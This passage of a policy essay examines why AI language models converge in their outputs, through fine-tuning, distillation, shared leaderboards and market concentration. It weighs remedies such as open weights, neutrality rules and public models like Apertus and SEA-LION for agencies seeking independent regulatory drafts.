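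Fine-tuning can introduce convergence as well as amplify it, although the paper's summary says it can only do the latter. Five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to teach it, and developers can repeat an idea in their training data as often as they like. The experiment shows that teaching a new idea takes deliberate effort, while a familiar one spreads from a single example.

Base models can also show the same collapse with no fine-tuning. Asked simply to complete a metaphor about time, they gave varied answers. When Fortier and colleagues put a cheerful assistant's opening, "Sure! Happy to help," in front of the same text, each model settled on a few comparisons:

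| Topic | Llama 3.1 | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

In the table, each of the three models narrows to a few answers, but not always to the same ones. They agree on doubt and language and differ on nostalgia. Only the agreement harms someone who can choose among several vendors. Two repetitive models still give that person two options if they repeat different things.

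Buyers may not get different answers from two models that differ only in post-training. Models that two vendors fine-tune from the same open-weight base probably both inherit its most common answers, as does a sovereign model that a government builds on a foreign base. But the evidence is limited to metaphors on five topics and fine-tuning of one small model, and Fortier and colleagues didn't test changing the whole fine-tuning dataset.

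### What post-training adds

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides some evidence on that question. It studies Olmo 3, whose developer publishes the model at every stage, and compares versions trained on different data. The "Think" version learned from 2.3 million worked solutions written by other developers' models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The "Instruct" version started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a broader mix, including answers by several of OpenAI's GPT models. The "RL-Zero" versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without first imitating examples.

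| Change in variety, as a share of the base model's | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% | none |
| Preference training | −4% | −23% | none |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% | −7% |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% | 93% |

The broader data restored some of the variety that the two-teacher data had removed, but preference training then removed most of it again. By the end, 16 answers from Think or Instruct contained about as much variety as 1.8 completely different answers, compared with 3.4 for the base model. On PRISM, a set of questions that includes contested topics, the Think version lost 78 percent of the base model's variety.

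These figures describe variety within one model, so they don't show that Olmo became more like its teachers. That is likely, though, when a model learns by imitation, and any other developer's model that learned from the same teachers would become more like them too. Preference training can have a similar effect. GPT models judged some of the answer pairs for Instruct, and if several developers use the same judge, its judgments become a shared reward signal.

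The effect of shared benchmarks is harder to assess. Developers who reward correct answers will get models that agree on correct answers, which is harmless. The concern is that models will also share mistakes, and the evidence on this conflicts. In the leaderboard study by Kim and colleagues, more accurate models had more of their mistakes in common. But in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 224 programming problems and found that the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, while the weaker models tended to make the same simple errors. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so a buyer can't assume that the best models are either the most or the least alike.

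Differences in style remain after all this training. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measures similarity on a scale where a score near 1 means that two models' answers are almost as close to each other as one model's own answers are. Models scored 0.91 for meaning, but 0.34 for overlap in wording and 0.36 for the use of bold and other emphasis. An official comparing two such drafts could easily think they differ in substance when they differ mostly in wording and formatting.

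### Models trained on each other's outputs

Distillation can also run in several directions at once, when developers train on outputs from each other's models or on web pages those models helped write. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) represents this as a network. In each round, every model trains on its own real data and on outputs from the models it is linked to.

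The line from the rail-safety example shows the effect. Suppose one drafter's own data would put its ideal at 10 and another's would put it at 4. Each now trains half on its own data and half on the other's outputs. If a model's ideal ends up at the average of its training data, the two settle where

*x* = (10 + *y*)/2  and  *y* = (4 + *x*)/2

which gives *x* = 8 and *y* = 6. The gap has shrunk from 6 to 2. For the chooser at 5, the change of side matters more than the smaller gap. With both drafters now above 5, competition ends at 6 instead of 5 if they care about the rule itself.

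For larger networks, Wei and colleagues prove that

variance between models' outputs ≤ variance between their real data / (1 + λμ)²

where λ is the ratio of model-written to real data and μ measures how tightly the network is connected. This version assumes that links run equally in both directions and that each model reproduces its training mix exactly. With four models that each train half on real data and draw the rest equally from the other three, at most 18 percent of the original variance survives. If each takes nine tenths of its model-written data from itself, up to 78 percent can survive.

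Wei and colleagues tested the idea with four small image generators, each trained on different categories of photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset. The generators generally became more alike with more model-generated data and denser links between them. When each generator retrained only on its own outputs, they stayed different from one another, but because they were becoming unstable, so the differences would not help anyone choose between them. Image generators differ greatly from language models drafting regulations, and companies also filter the text they train on, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence of its size.

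### Four ways to vary the pipeline

The most fundamental change would be to train base models on separate or licensed data, such as an archive that rivals can't use. In the network theory, differences in real data are the only useful source of lasting difference, and the work by Fortier and colleagues also points to pretraining. But they found in a preliminary analysis that how often a comparison appears in the pretraining text doesn't by itself predict whether a model will converge on it, so it is unclear how much distinctive text, or what kind, a developer would need. Replacing web text with such data would probably make the model worse at most things, but adding the data to web text wouldn't necessarily do so. For a rail rule, decades of accident investigations and union submissions would be a more useful difference than another copy of the web.

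*Limits on distillation* would restrict training one model on another's outputs. Karouzos and colleagues' results suggest that this preserves variety, but also show why developers distil. On school mathematics problems, the Think version got 93 percent right at the first attempt, while the RL-Zero versions, which had no teacher, got 49 to 61 percent. An AI judge preferred stories by Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time, but preferred RL-Zero's only about half the time. RL-Zero also skipped preference training, so distillation doesn't account for the whole gap. A total ban would still make models worse, and would be hard to enforce because so much text on the web already comes from models. A milder rule would let developers use rivals' outputs for mathematics and code, where models should converge on the right answer, but not for policy questions. Using more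 teachers would not keep models different if every developer used the same ones.

Developers can also give their models *different objectives or constitutions*, which are written principles a model learns to follow. This could change which side a drafter takes, and the competition on the line requires opposing sides. Pradhan and colleagues found that vendors' models already differ in this respect. Different constitutions are less likely to change what a drafter overlooks. If a base model rarely connects rail safety with the people who repair the track, a pro-industry version and a pro-labour version might make opposite arguments about passengers and both leave out those workers. Quality need not suffer, since neither constitution makes the model less capable. To test this directly, researchers could train one base model under two constitutions and count the omissions the two versions share.

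Finally, *post-training can reward variety*. Karouzos and colleagues list several methods for this but didn't test them. Their data suggest that developers could try to restore some of the lost variety without accepting errors. Some of that variety consisted of wrong answers, but when they counted only correct answers, 83 percent of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions and 38 percent on a programming test.

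But these methods generally reward a model for varying its own answers, not for differing from a rival, so two models could still offer the same ten ideas. Rewarding distance from a rival's outputs would address this, but a model could earn that reward by being odd or wrong. The developer would have to reward difference only among drafts that pass a quality check.

### One model playing several drafters

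All four changes take time and money, and only a developer can make them. An agency can instead tell one model to write as a regulator, then as a rail operator and then as a union, which takes almost no extra time or money. Experiments by Collina and colleagues showed that mixing many such personas can fit a chooser's preferences much better than any single persona. The question is how much new content the personas add.

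Rewording a request does little to vary the answers. Jiang and colleagues gave 42 models 30 requests and four or five paraphrases of each. Answers to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for answers to different wordings.

Instructions to be original have a larger effect, mainly by making the most common answer less frequent. When Schaeffer and colleagues used their strongest prompts, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of the answers they could classify to about 35 percent. The variety of ideas rose only from the equivalent of 3.3 equally common ideas to 4.0, and this increase wasn't statistically significant. The researchers didn't establish whether the answers were any good.

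Examples can shift a model further. Fortier and colleagues showed a base model three familiar metaphors before asking for one about time, and 99 percent of its answers used a river or a thief. After three less conventional examples, 71 percent of its answers used something else, including 26 different comparisons. The base model could evidently produce many alternatives that it rarely gave by default. An agency might get more varied drafts by showing a model three unusual past rules than by telling it to be creative.

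Code provides the clearest comparison between changing the prompt and changing the model, because tests show exactly where each version fails. Nogueira and colleagues formed groups of three programs and let the majority decide. They then calculated how much of the benefit expected from independent failures each group achieved:

| What the three programs have in common or vary | Same for all three | Different |
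|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |

One prompt asked for unconventional solutions, but it made almost no difference. On unusual inputs, such as the largest values a program must handle, failures overlapped even more, and programs by the same model became especially alike. That is a bad sign for regulations, because the clause a draft leaves out often concerns an unusual case.

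No combination of models beat the best single model, which solved 98 percent of its problems, compared with 97 percent for the best pair. These percentages exclude programs that failed a basic check, and the models were mostly small or old. The result is less discouraging for drafting, because a majority vote needs two correct programs out of three, while an official who can recognise quality needs only one good draft.

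Prompting can recover a missing point only if the model already has the relevant knowledge. Suppose a model omits an important point in 30 percent of its drafts. In a third of those cases it has the knowledge but doesn't use it, and in the others the knowledge was never in its training data. Even perfect prompting would only reduce the omissions to 20 percent of drafts. Fixing the rest would require new documents or a model trained on different ones.

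Role-playing helped GPT-5 cover more of the human comments in DOCKET, so the method is worth using. But a model asked to speak for a union will say what it predicts unions would say. Someone also has to think of the roles, and if the official forgets that contractors repair the track at night, the model won't be asked to play one.

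## Will the market keep models different without help?

Training a model to differ from its rivals takes deliberate effort, and developers will make that effort on their own only if it is profitable. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) gives the best reason to expect that it will be. It starts with the word game Scattergories, in which players get a letter and a category, such as S and "fish", and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. "Salmon" is correct but risky, because others will think of it too. A player who sees a rival using ChatGPT therefore has a good reason to use a different chatbot.

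In Raghavan's model, several producers each use an AI tool to make one item, which can be of many types. A producer who is alone in offering type *k* earns its full value, *d*ₖ. If *C*ₖ producers offer it, each earns

*d*ₖ / *C*ₖ^γ

where a larger γ means a heavier penalty for duplication. With γ = 1, they split the value equally. In Scattergories γ is infinite, since duplicates score nothing. Producers can change their prompts and settings to spread their output over more types, but they can't change which types their tool favours.

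Suppose there are two producers, two types worth 3 and 2, and γ is 1. If both always make the more valuable type, each earns 1.5, and either could earn 2 by switching. So they mix:

| How often each producer makes the type worth 3 | Average value supplied | Chance that someone makes the other type |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 3.0 | 0% |
| 80% (equilibrium) | 3.6 | 36% |
| 60% (best for everyone) | 3.8 | 64% |

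Competition makes output more varied, but less varied than would be best, because a producer that makes the popular type takes part of its earnings from its rival. Raghavan proves that this holds in general when all producers use the same tool. Adding producers or increasing the penalty makes output more varied, but never more than is socially optimal. The equilibrium always provides at least half of the greatest possible value.

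Raghavan then had six small language models play Scattergories with 25 combinations of letter and category. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92 percent of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68 percent. But with more players Phi-3.5 did better, and when players could choose between the two, a clear majority chose Phi-3.5. When Llama's answers became more varied, it was mainly because more of them were wrong, while Phi had a larger range of valid answers. For every pair of models, both kept some users once enough people were playing. An agency that tests each model alone and buys the two with the highest scores could miss the most useful second drafter.

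Rewarding AI systems for being different doesn't guarantee that they can be. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a city, and rewarded them for not matching another player. Two people matched 4 percent of the time, while two copies of the same model matched 27 percent of the time. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies did. Models also matched less often when told to list many answers and pick one at random, but random choice is a poor way to decide what a regulation should require.

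### A chooser who settles for the safe draft

Raghavan's result is about markets that penalise similarity, and not every market does. For example, teachers who use AI to write homework have little reason to vary it until other teachers publish their solutions. A rail agency loses nothing if an aviation agency's rules follow the same pattern as its own.

Whether a vendor gains by offering an unusual draft depends on what buyers do when they can't get one. Suppose two vendors can each offer either a safe draft or an unusual one, and 60 percent of agencies prefer the safe draft while the rest prefer the unusual one. If both vendors offer the same kind, each gets half of the agencies that buy it.

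| If an agency can't get the draft it prefers, it | Each vendor's share if both play safe | Share for a vendor that switches to the unusual draft |
|---|---|---|
| keeps the fallback | 30% | 40% |
| accepts the other draft | 50% | 40% |

In the first row, as in Raghavan's model, unmet demand gives one vendor a reason to be different. In the second, both vendors choose the safe option, and 40 percent of agencies never see the draft they would have preferred. The second row seems closer to government work, where an official with a deadline will usually take an adequate draft over none.

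More vendors would help. If *n* vendors all offer the safe draft, each gets 1/*n* of the market, so an unusual draft is worth offering only if more than that share of agencies prefers it. A third vendor would be enough in this example, since 40 percent is more than a third. But a draft that only 5 percent of agencies prefer would be worth offering only if there were more than 20 vendors.

### Why rivals crowd together

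Harold Hotelling described a related problem in 1929, in which sellers choose where to locate along a line. Suppose agencies' ideals are spread evenly from 0 to 10, prices are fixed, and each agency buys from the nearer of two vendors. With vendors at 2.5 and 7.5, each serves half the agencies, and the average agency is 1.25 steps from its vendor. But if the first vendor moves to 7.4, it wins almost three quarters of the market. The second vendor has to respond, and the two end up side by side at 5. Each still serves half the agencies, but the average distance doubles to 2.5.

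When drafters competed for a single chooser at 5, the same pull toward the centre gave the chooser exactly what it wanted, but it does harm when many choosers with different ideals depend on the same few models. The pull is weaker when vendors compete on price, because buyers of near-identical products take the cheaper one, which gives vendors a reason to stay apart. It is also weaker if a vendor can adjust its model for each customer, although that won't necessarily change what the model overlooks.

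Public leaderboards could make AI models more alike by giving every developer the same target. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which developers divide their investment among skills, such as coding and mathematics, to win head-to-head comparisons. Developers that find the same skills easy to improve tend to build similar AI models, while a developer with a lasting advantage in one skill may specialise in it. But the shared scoring can also lead developers with very different strengths to build AI models with nearly identical skill profiles.

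They compared this theory with ratings from LM Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models' answers is better. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53 percent, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth shrank by 66 percent. Developers improved most in the skills where they were furthest behind. For every additional 10 points a developer trailed the best rival in a skill, its improvement tended to be 4.8 points larger.

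The models didn't all develop the same strengths, however. On average, developers' profiles were about as similar as you'd expect by chance. Google's and Meta's models tended to be relatively good at creative writing and weaker at coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's fell into a different group. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and skill, the relative strength or weakness lasted through every quarter. But overall specialisation declined later in the period.

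For an agency, this is good evidence that more developers now have models that can write a competent draft, but weaker evidence that the drafts are independent. LM Arena records which answers people like, not what the answers leave out, so two models with different scores for creative writing could still leave out the same group of workers.

### The better tool that everyone shares

Buyers can also reduce variety without pressure from developers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied firms that can rank job applicants with either their own recruiters or a more accurate shared algorithm. They proved that every firm may rationally choose the algorithm even though they would all do better if they all used their own recruiters.

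A simplified example shows how. Two firms want the one outstanding candidate in a large pool. They hire one person each, in random order. The shared tool ranks the outstanding candidate first 60 percent of the time and second 12 percent of the time. Each firm's recruiter puts that person first only 50 percent of the time, but the recruiters' errors are independent of each other's and of the tool's. A firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate is then:

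| | Rival uses the tool | Rival uses its recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the tool | 36% | 45% |
| Firm uses its recruiter | 35% | 37.5% |

Each firm does better with the tool whatever its rival does, so both use it and each has a 36 percent chance. If both had kept their recruiters, each would have had 37.5 percent. They lose when the tool's first choice is wrong, because the second firm then hires the tool's second choice, which is right only 30 percent of the time, whereas a recruiter would be right half the time.

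The losses in published examples are also small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, the total loss is about 4 percent. In a hiring example from Ballestero and colleagues, 69 percent of recruits are highly productive if both firms' AI agents study the same documents, and 73 percent if they study different ones. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that self-interested choices always achieve at least half of the best possible total, provided that each source of advice is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg who wrote the 2021 paper with Raghavan.) This is a weak guarantee, but it rules out a near-total loss.

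Sharing isn't always a mistake, either. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, firms lose by sharing an algorithm only when it is somewhat more accurate than their recruiters. If it is far more accurate, they are better off sharing it. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. The same probably applies to drafters, since a second model much worse than the first may add too little to justify reading its drafts.

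The hiring result only partly applies to drafting. The firms lose because they compete for the same person, whereas two agencies can both adopt the same good draft. An agency that pays for a second drafter also gets the benefit itself. But agencies share an interest in keeping a second developer in business, and no single contract is likely to decide whether it survives. If each agency reasonably buys the most accurate model, they could all end up without another developer to supply a rival draft.

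### Scale and the three leading developers

Training costs also push the market toward fewer developers. Developing a model is expensive, but serving one more customer costs relatively little. If two developers with equal costs split a market evenly, each must recover twice as much training cost per customer as a single developer would. Large developers can also learn from their users. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes a loop in which a better system attracts more users, whose data helps improve it. Some scholars therefore see the market as a natural monopoly, one that a single firm can serve more cheaply than several.

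The market hasn't become a monopoly. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, a May 2026 commentary by Ramzanali and Wheeler for the Brookings Institution, named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant developers. Their positions have also changed quickly. According to the investment firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's share of business spending on access to models fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27 percent by 2025, when Anthropic had 40 percent and Google had 21 percent.

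*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, warns that a change of market leader may only mean a "serial monopoly", in which one firm after another dominates for a while. That would matter for drafting too, because if every agency moves to whichever model is best that month, it will use different models over time without ever having two drafts to compare.

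Raman and colleagues found a broader spread on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. The effective number of companies whose models were used, which gives more weight to companies with larger shares, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. But OpenRouter's users have already made it easy to switch, so ministries with long contracts probably behave differently.

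The companies that build products on these models are less varied than the number of brands suggests. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that nine in ten start-ups in one 2025 intake of Y Combinator, a prominent start-up programme, were built around AI, and that nearly all of those depended on the three leading developers. Some companies are also linked by investment. Google has invested billions in Anthropic, its competitor, and OpenAI's fund has invested in Harvey, a legal AI company that uses OpenAI's models among others. Shared ownership may give the owners of two models less reason to expose each other's omissions, although it doesn't make the models overlook the same things.

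Developers might also stop selling their best models. Corrigan describes how AT&T held back an answering machine invented at its Bell Labs because it feared harming its telephone business. An AI developer could keep its strongest model to itself to speed up its research or give its products an advantage. Agencies would then have to compare drafts from weaker models. A developer that wanted to influence an AI regulation could respond to the agency's draft using a better model than any the agency could buy.

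### Open weights as a source of rival drafts

Open-weight models offer some protection against this. An agency that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever its developer later decides, and can train it further on material that commercial vendors lack, such as decades of accident reports. The best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, although Ramzanali and Rajan cite evidence that the gap has narrowed. A somewhat weaker model can be good enough to supply a second draft if that draft covers different points.

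Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Mistral and many other companies signed Microsoft's July open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic did not sign it. The signatories argue that open weights create competition among developers and keep customers from being locked in to one provider. They ask policymakers to keep "the frontier plural" by avoiding premature restrictions.

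The letter is best read as a statement by companies with a financial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and many of the smaller signatories would otherwise have to pay for access to closed models. The argument about lock-in is still sound, because a customer with its own copy of a model is harder to cut off. The signatories offer less support for the claim about rivalry and say little about whether the rivals would differ.

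They also defend distillation as a legitimate and widely used technique. It helps small developers catch up, but it also makes models more alike. How independent models are depends much more on the number of separately trained base models than on the number of companies that adapt them.

Open models may not weaken the leading companies much either. Corrigan points out that a dominant firm can release an open model to draw other developers into its ecosystem, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave this as a reason for opening the Llama models. Corrigan also doubts that smaller developers will always find it profitable to keep releasing open models.

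### Different models or different sellers?

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a *neutrality* law, modelled on rules for telephone and broadband companies. A developer that sells access to its model would have to treat similar customers alike in price, speed and quality, even if some compete with its own products. It could still refuse service to prevent fraud or protect security. The draft law would also ban fees for switching to another model or using several at once.

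Their main example is Windsurf, a coding tool that lets users choose among more than 20 models. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic gave the company less than a week's notice before cutting off its direct access to Claude models. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. A company that sells agencies a tool for comparing drafts could lose access to one of its models just as quickly.

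Ramzanali and Wheeler support similar duties. They note that the European Union's Digital Markets Act already bans such discrimination by large platforms, but that the European Commission has decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

Neutrality would mostly preserve variety among sellers rather than among models. Equal access to one model could keep several companies that build on it in business, and it might weaken a company's reason to train its own. The ban on fees for using several models is more useful to people choosing between drafts, because it makes comparison cheaper and could bring some revenue to the second-best developer.

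Corrigan comes closer to the problem of shared blind spots, warning of a "digital monoculture" in which a few developers make nearly identical technologies. The proposed remedies include making it easier to switch between cloud providers, a government-run cloud, funding for open models and research into small models that need less data and computing power. Corrigan's main concerns are innovation and national security, so the proposals need a separate assessment as ways to get independent drafts:

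| Proposal | What it would mainly do | Would it add differently trained models? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access to existing models | Protect companies that build on them | No |
| No fees for using several models | Make comparing drafts cheaper | Not directly, but it could help existing rivals survive |
| Cheaper or public computing power | Make it easier to train a new model | Perhaps, though new developers may use the same data |
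| Funding for open-weight models | Keep downloadable drafters available | Only if it pays for new base models |
| Research into small models | Make other training methods practical | More likely, if developers train them on different data |

Changing how people compare models would be cheaper than any of these. Raghavan suggests that leaderboards could show more than two answers at a time. Suppose again that 60 percent of people prefer a safe answer and 40 percent an unusual one. If voters see one of each, the safe answer wins. If they see two safe answers and one unusual one, the safe answers get about 30 percent each and the unusual one wins with 40. A developer that wanted to top such a leaderboard would have a reason to build something its rivals hadn't, if enough people liked it.

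## What do public and sovereign models add?

A government that doesn't expect the market to keep models different can pay for a model of its own. A public body has no product to sell, so its model's slant should come from a different source than the vendors'. In the rail-safety example, vendors at 10 and 9 leave the official with a rule at 8, and adding a public drafter at 4 would bring the rule to the official's ideal of 5.

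Campaigners call such systems *public AI*. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a report on the idea in 2024. Its co-author Nik Marda told Tech Brew (2024) that government schemes and non-profit labs could form the basis of "a meaningful public counterpoint to the private AI ecosystem." The Public AI Network and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator have also made proposals. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, written with support from the group Open Future, builds on the work of all three. It argues that AI systems increasingly reflect the values and economic incentives of the companies that make them. It calls on governments to ensure that there is always at least one fully open-source model close in capability to the best commercial ones. The developer of a fully open model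 publishes its training data and code as well as its trained parameters. An agency could then check, for instance, whether the training text included any submissions from rail unions, which it usually can't do with an ordinary open-weight model.

A related article on the OECD's AI policy site, also called *Public AI*, warns that without public infrastructure every AI system in use, including those in schools and hospitals, will follow a commercial logic. It advises governments not to compete with commercial systems, but also to build models as close to the frontier as possible. For drafting, a public model has to compete with commercial ones, because a draft that no official would pick puts no pressure on vendors.

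### Paying for a model, controlling it and building it

A public body can fund a model it doesn't control, or control a model built on another developer's base model. Sieker and colleagues rank projects on a six-level "gradient of publicness". Companies' open-source tools are at the bottom, and Spain's Alia, which uses public data, models and computers, is at the top. OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, relies on commercial computing and is one level below Alia.

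This ranking is useful for deciding what to fund, but it doesn't measure whether a model's drafts would differ from a vendor's. The Allen Institute trains its own base models, yet its Olmo 3 assistants were trained partly on answers from OpenAI's and Chinese companies' models. So an almost fully public model can still get many of its habits as an assistant from private companies' models.

Three programmes show how funding, control and technical independence come apart:

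| | Apertus (Switzerland) | SEA-LION (Singapore) | National competition (South Korea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | Time on a national supercomputer | Part of a S$70 million programme | About $350 million for several teams |
| Who builds the models | Two public universities and a supercomputing centre | AI Singapore, a national programme | Mostly private companies, under ministry rules |
| Base model | Its own | Alibaba's, Google's or Meta's, or Apertus | Each team's own |
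| Training text | Public and documented, about 40% of it not in English | The base model's, plus Southeast Asian text | Each team's own, plus Korean text that the state bought for all |
| Quality | Behind open-weight models of the same size on several skills | Strong on a regional test | Best entry ranked tenth in the world on one index |
| Known uses | Translating official documents, newsroom research | Tools for local businesses and non-profits | Two teams' models are on the civil-service platform |

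### Singapore borrows its base models

SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) shares its S$70 million programme with a second national model, MERaLiON. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025) described SEA-LION as a model that understands the region rather than a frontier model competing on global leaderboards.

TechNode (2025) reported in November that AI Singapore had moved the project from Meta's models to Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba had trained the new base model, Qwen3-32B, on 36 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. The Singapore version was trained on another 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, less than 0.3 percent as many. It ranked first among open-source models of up to 200 billion parameters on a test of the region's languages. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes a later version,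 made by post-training another Qwen model in English and Southeast Asian languages.

Cost helps explain this, although the price of a single base model may not be the main obstacle. A Korean start-up trained a strong one for about $15 million in computing, so Singapore could perhaps have afforded its own. But it would soon have had to train another to keep up, whereas it could download and adapt Alibaba's next model. Any programme that has to justify its results every year has the same incentive to adapt someone else's model.

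An agency in the region could still gain from the adapted model, which may cover local laws, languages and customs that other vendors' models omit. On other subjects, it probably has many of the same omissions as Qwen, since fine-tuning tends to leave much of a base model's behaviour in place. It is uncertain how many remain, because the adaptation used 100 billion tokens, far more than the small fine-tuning experiments did.

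Singapore has also avoided tying itself to one supplier. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists versions of SEA-LION built on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus. Researchers could use these to measure what survives fine-tuning, by having the Qwen and Apertus versions draft the same rules as the original Qwen and Apertus. If the drafts from the two SEA-LION versions leave out the same things, the regional training matters most. If each version's draft leaves out what its base model's draft does, then a country that adapts a foreign model gains local expertise but not drafts that are independent of the base model.

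Control over a downloaded model is also partial. AI Singapore can keep its copy of Qwen, but other organisations decide whether it gets the next version. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) point out in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that licences for open models are becoming more restrictive and that a company can stop releasing them.

### South Korea and the meaning of "from scratch"

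South Korea tried to avoid this dependence. In June 2025, its government announced a contest to develop a Korean model that performs about 95 percent as well as the world's leading ones. Fifteen groups applied, and five entered the first round: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. The government planned to drop one team about every six months and give the winners more support.

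According to Kan and colleagues, the state rented computing power equivalent to about 3,000 high-end chips for three of the teams in the first round, and spent about $45 million on data. Most of that money bought Korean books, news and broadcasts, which all the teams shared along with some government records. Each team also got about $2 million to buy its own data. The shared collection should make Korean models differ from American and Chinese ones, but it also makes them more like each other. A Korean official who compares drafts from two finalists may therefore get less variety than one who compares a finalist's draft with a foreign vendor's.

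The ministry's guidance required teams to do everything from design to pretraining themselves, which excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models. The dispute began when critics noticed that part of Naver's model closely matched part of Alibaba's Qwen. Naver had borrowed Qwen's encoders, separate networks that turn images and sound into numbers the language model can use. A Naver representative told The Asia Business Daily (*Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*) that the image encoder was a kind of tool and that Naver could replace it with its own.

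In January 2026 the ministry excluded Naver anyway. It accepted open-source software and foreign designs, but said an independent developer must start with fresh weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and train them itself. Naver had passed the performance test, according to Digital Today. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, objected that the rights to modify and run a model matter more than whether every part is new.

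Neither standard suits someone choosing between drafts. Under its standard, the ministry removed a developer for borrowing encoders, although the developer's language model was its own. Those encoders process pictures and sound, so they would have had little effect on which groups a written rail rule left out. Lee's standard would admit a fine-tuned Qwen, provided the licence was generous enough, even if the model left out everything that Qwen leaves out. A team could also meet the ministry's condition on weights by training a new model largely on text written by foreign models, and the new model would pick up their habits.

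For drafting, the test should cover the language model, the text it was trained on and any models whose outputs were used to train it. Officials should then check whether its omissions differ from those of the vendors' models they already use. The second round of the contest emphasized independence more, but its main categories were benchmark scores, expert reviews and user ratings, and a model could do well in all three while making the same mistakes as every rival.

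That round also removed the strongest model on the best-known test. Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 people, had taken the vacant fourth place. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, the entries scored as follows, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*:

| Team | Index score | Result in August 2026 |
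|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | Advanced |

The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG shrank to about 4. The other 75 points came from a Korean benchmark and from evaluations by experts and users. In *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026), the ministry's vice minister said that Motif had scored somewhat lower on usability and applicability. That could be a fair reason, since a benchmark score doesn't show whether officials can work with a model's drafts. But Kan and colleagues report that the user tests weren't blind, so well-known companies may have had an advantage.

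All the teams released their models openly, so Motif 3 remains available, but there may be no later version begun with Korean state support.

### How good does a public draft have to be?

The first objection to public models is that they are worse. Apertus is a fair test because its developers say they aren't competing with the leading companies. Federico Magnolfi works at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses the model. He estimated in Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched in 2025. The developers' own figures show that the largest version is well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

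Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, narrowed the gap with commercial models. The digital agency Liip tested it in a tool that answers Zurich residents' questions and found that it gave more useful answers and more readily declined to answer when it lacked information. It still trailed commercial models on faithfulness (whether the available sources support every part of an answer), which is a serious weakness for a legal draft.

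Part of the gap comes from the developers' choice to use only public, documented text and respect copyright requirements, while commercial developers can add licensed or undisclosed material. This restriction doesn't necessarily make a model independent, because a model trained on only part of its rivals' data may differ mainly in covering less. But Apertus may also have material its rivals lack, since about 40 percent of its training text is in languages other than English, compared with an estimated 10 percent for current models in general.

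A weaker model can still be the better second drafter if its omissions are different enough. Suppose the first vendor leaves out an important option in 30 percent of cases. If the two drafters' miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

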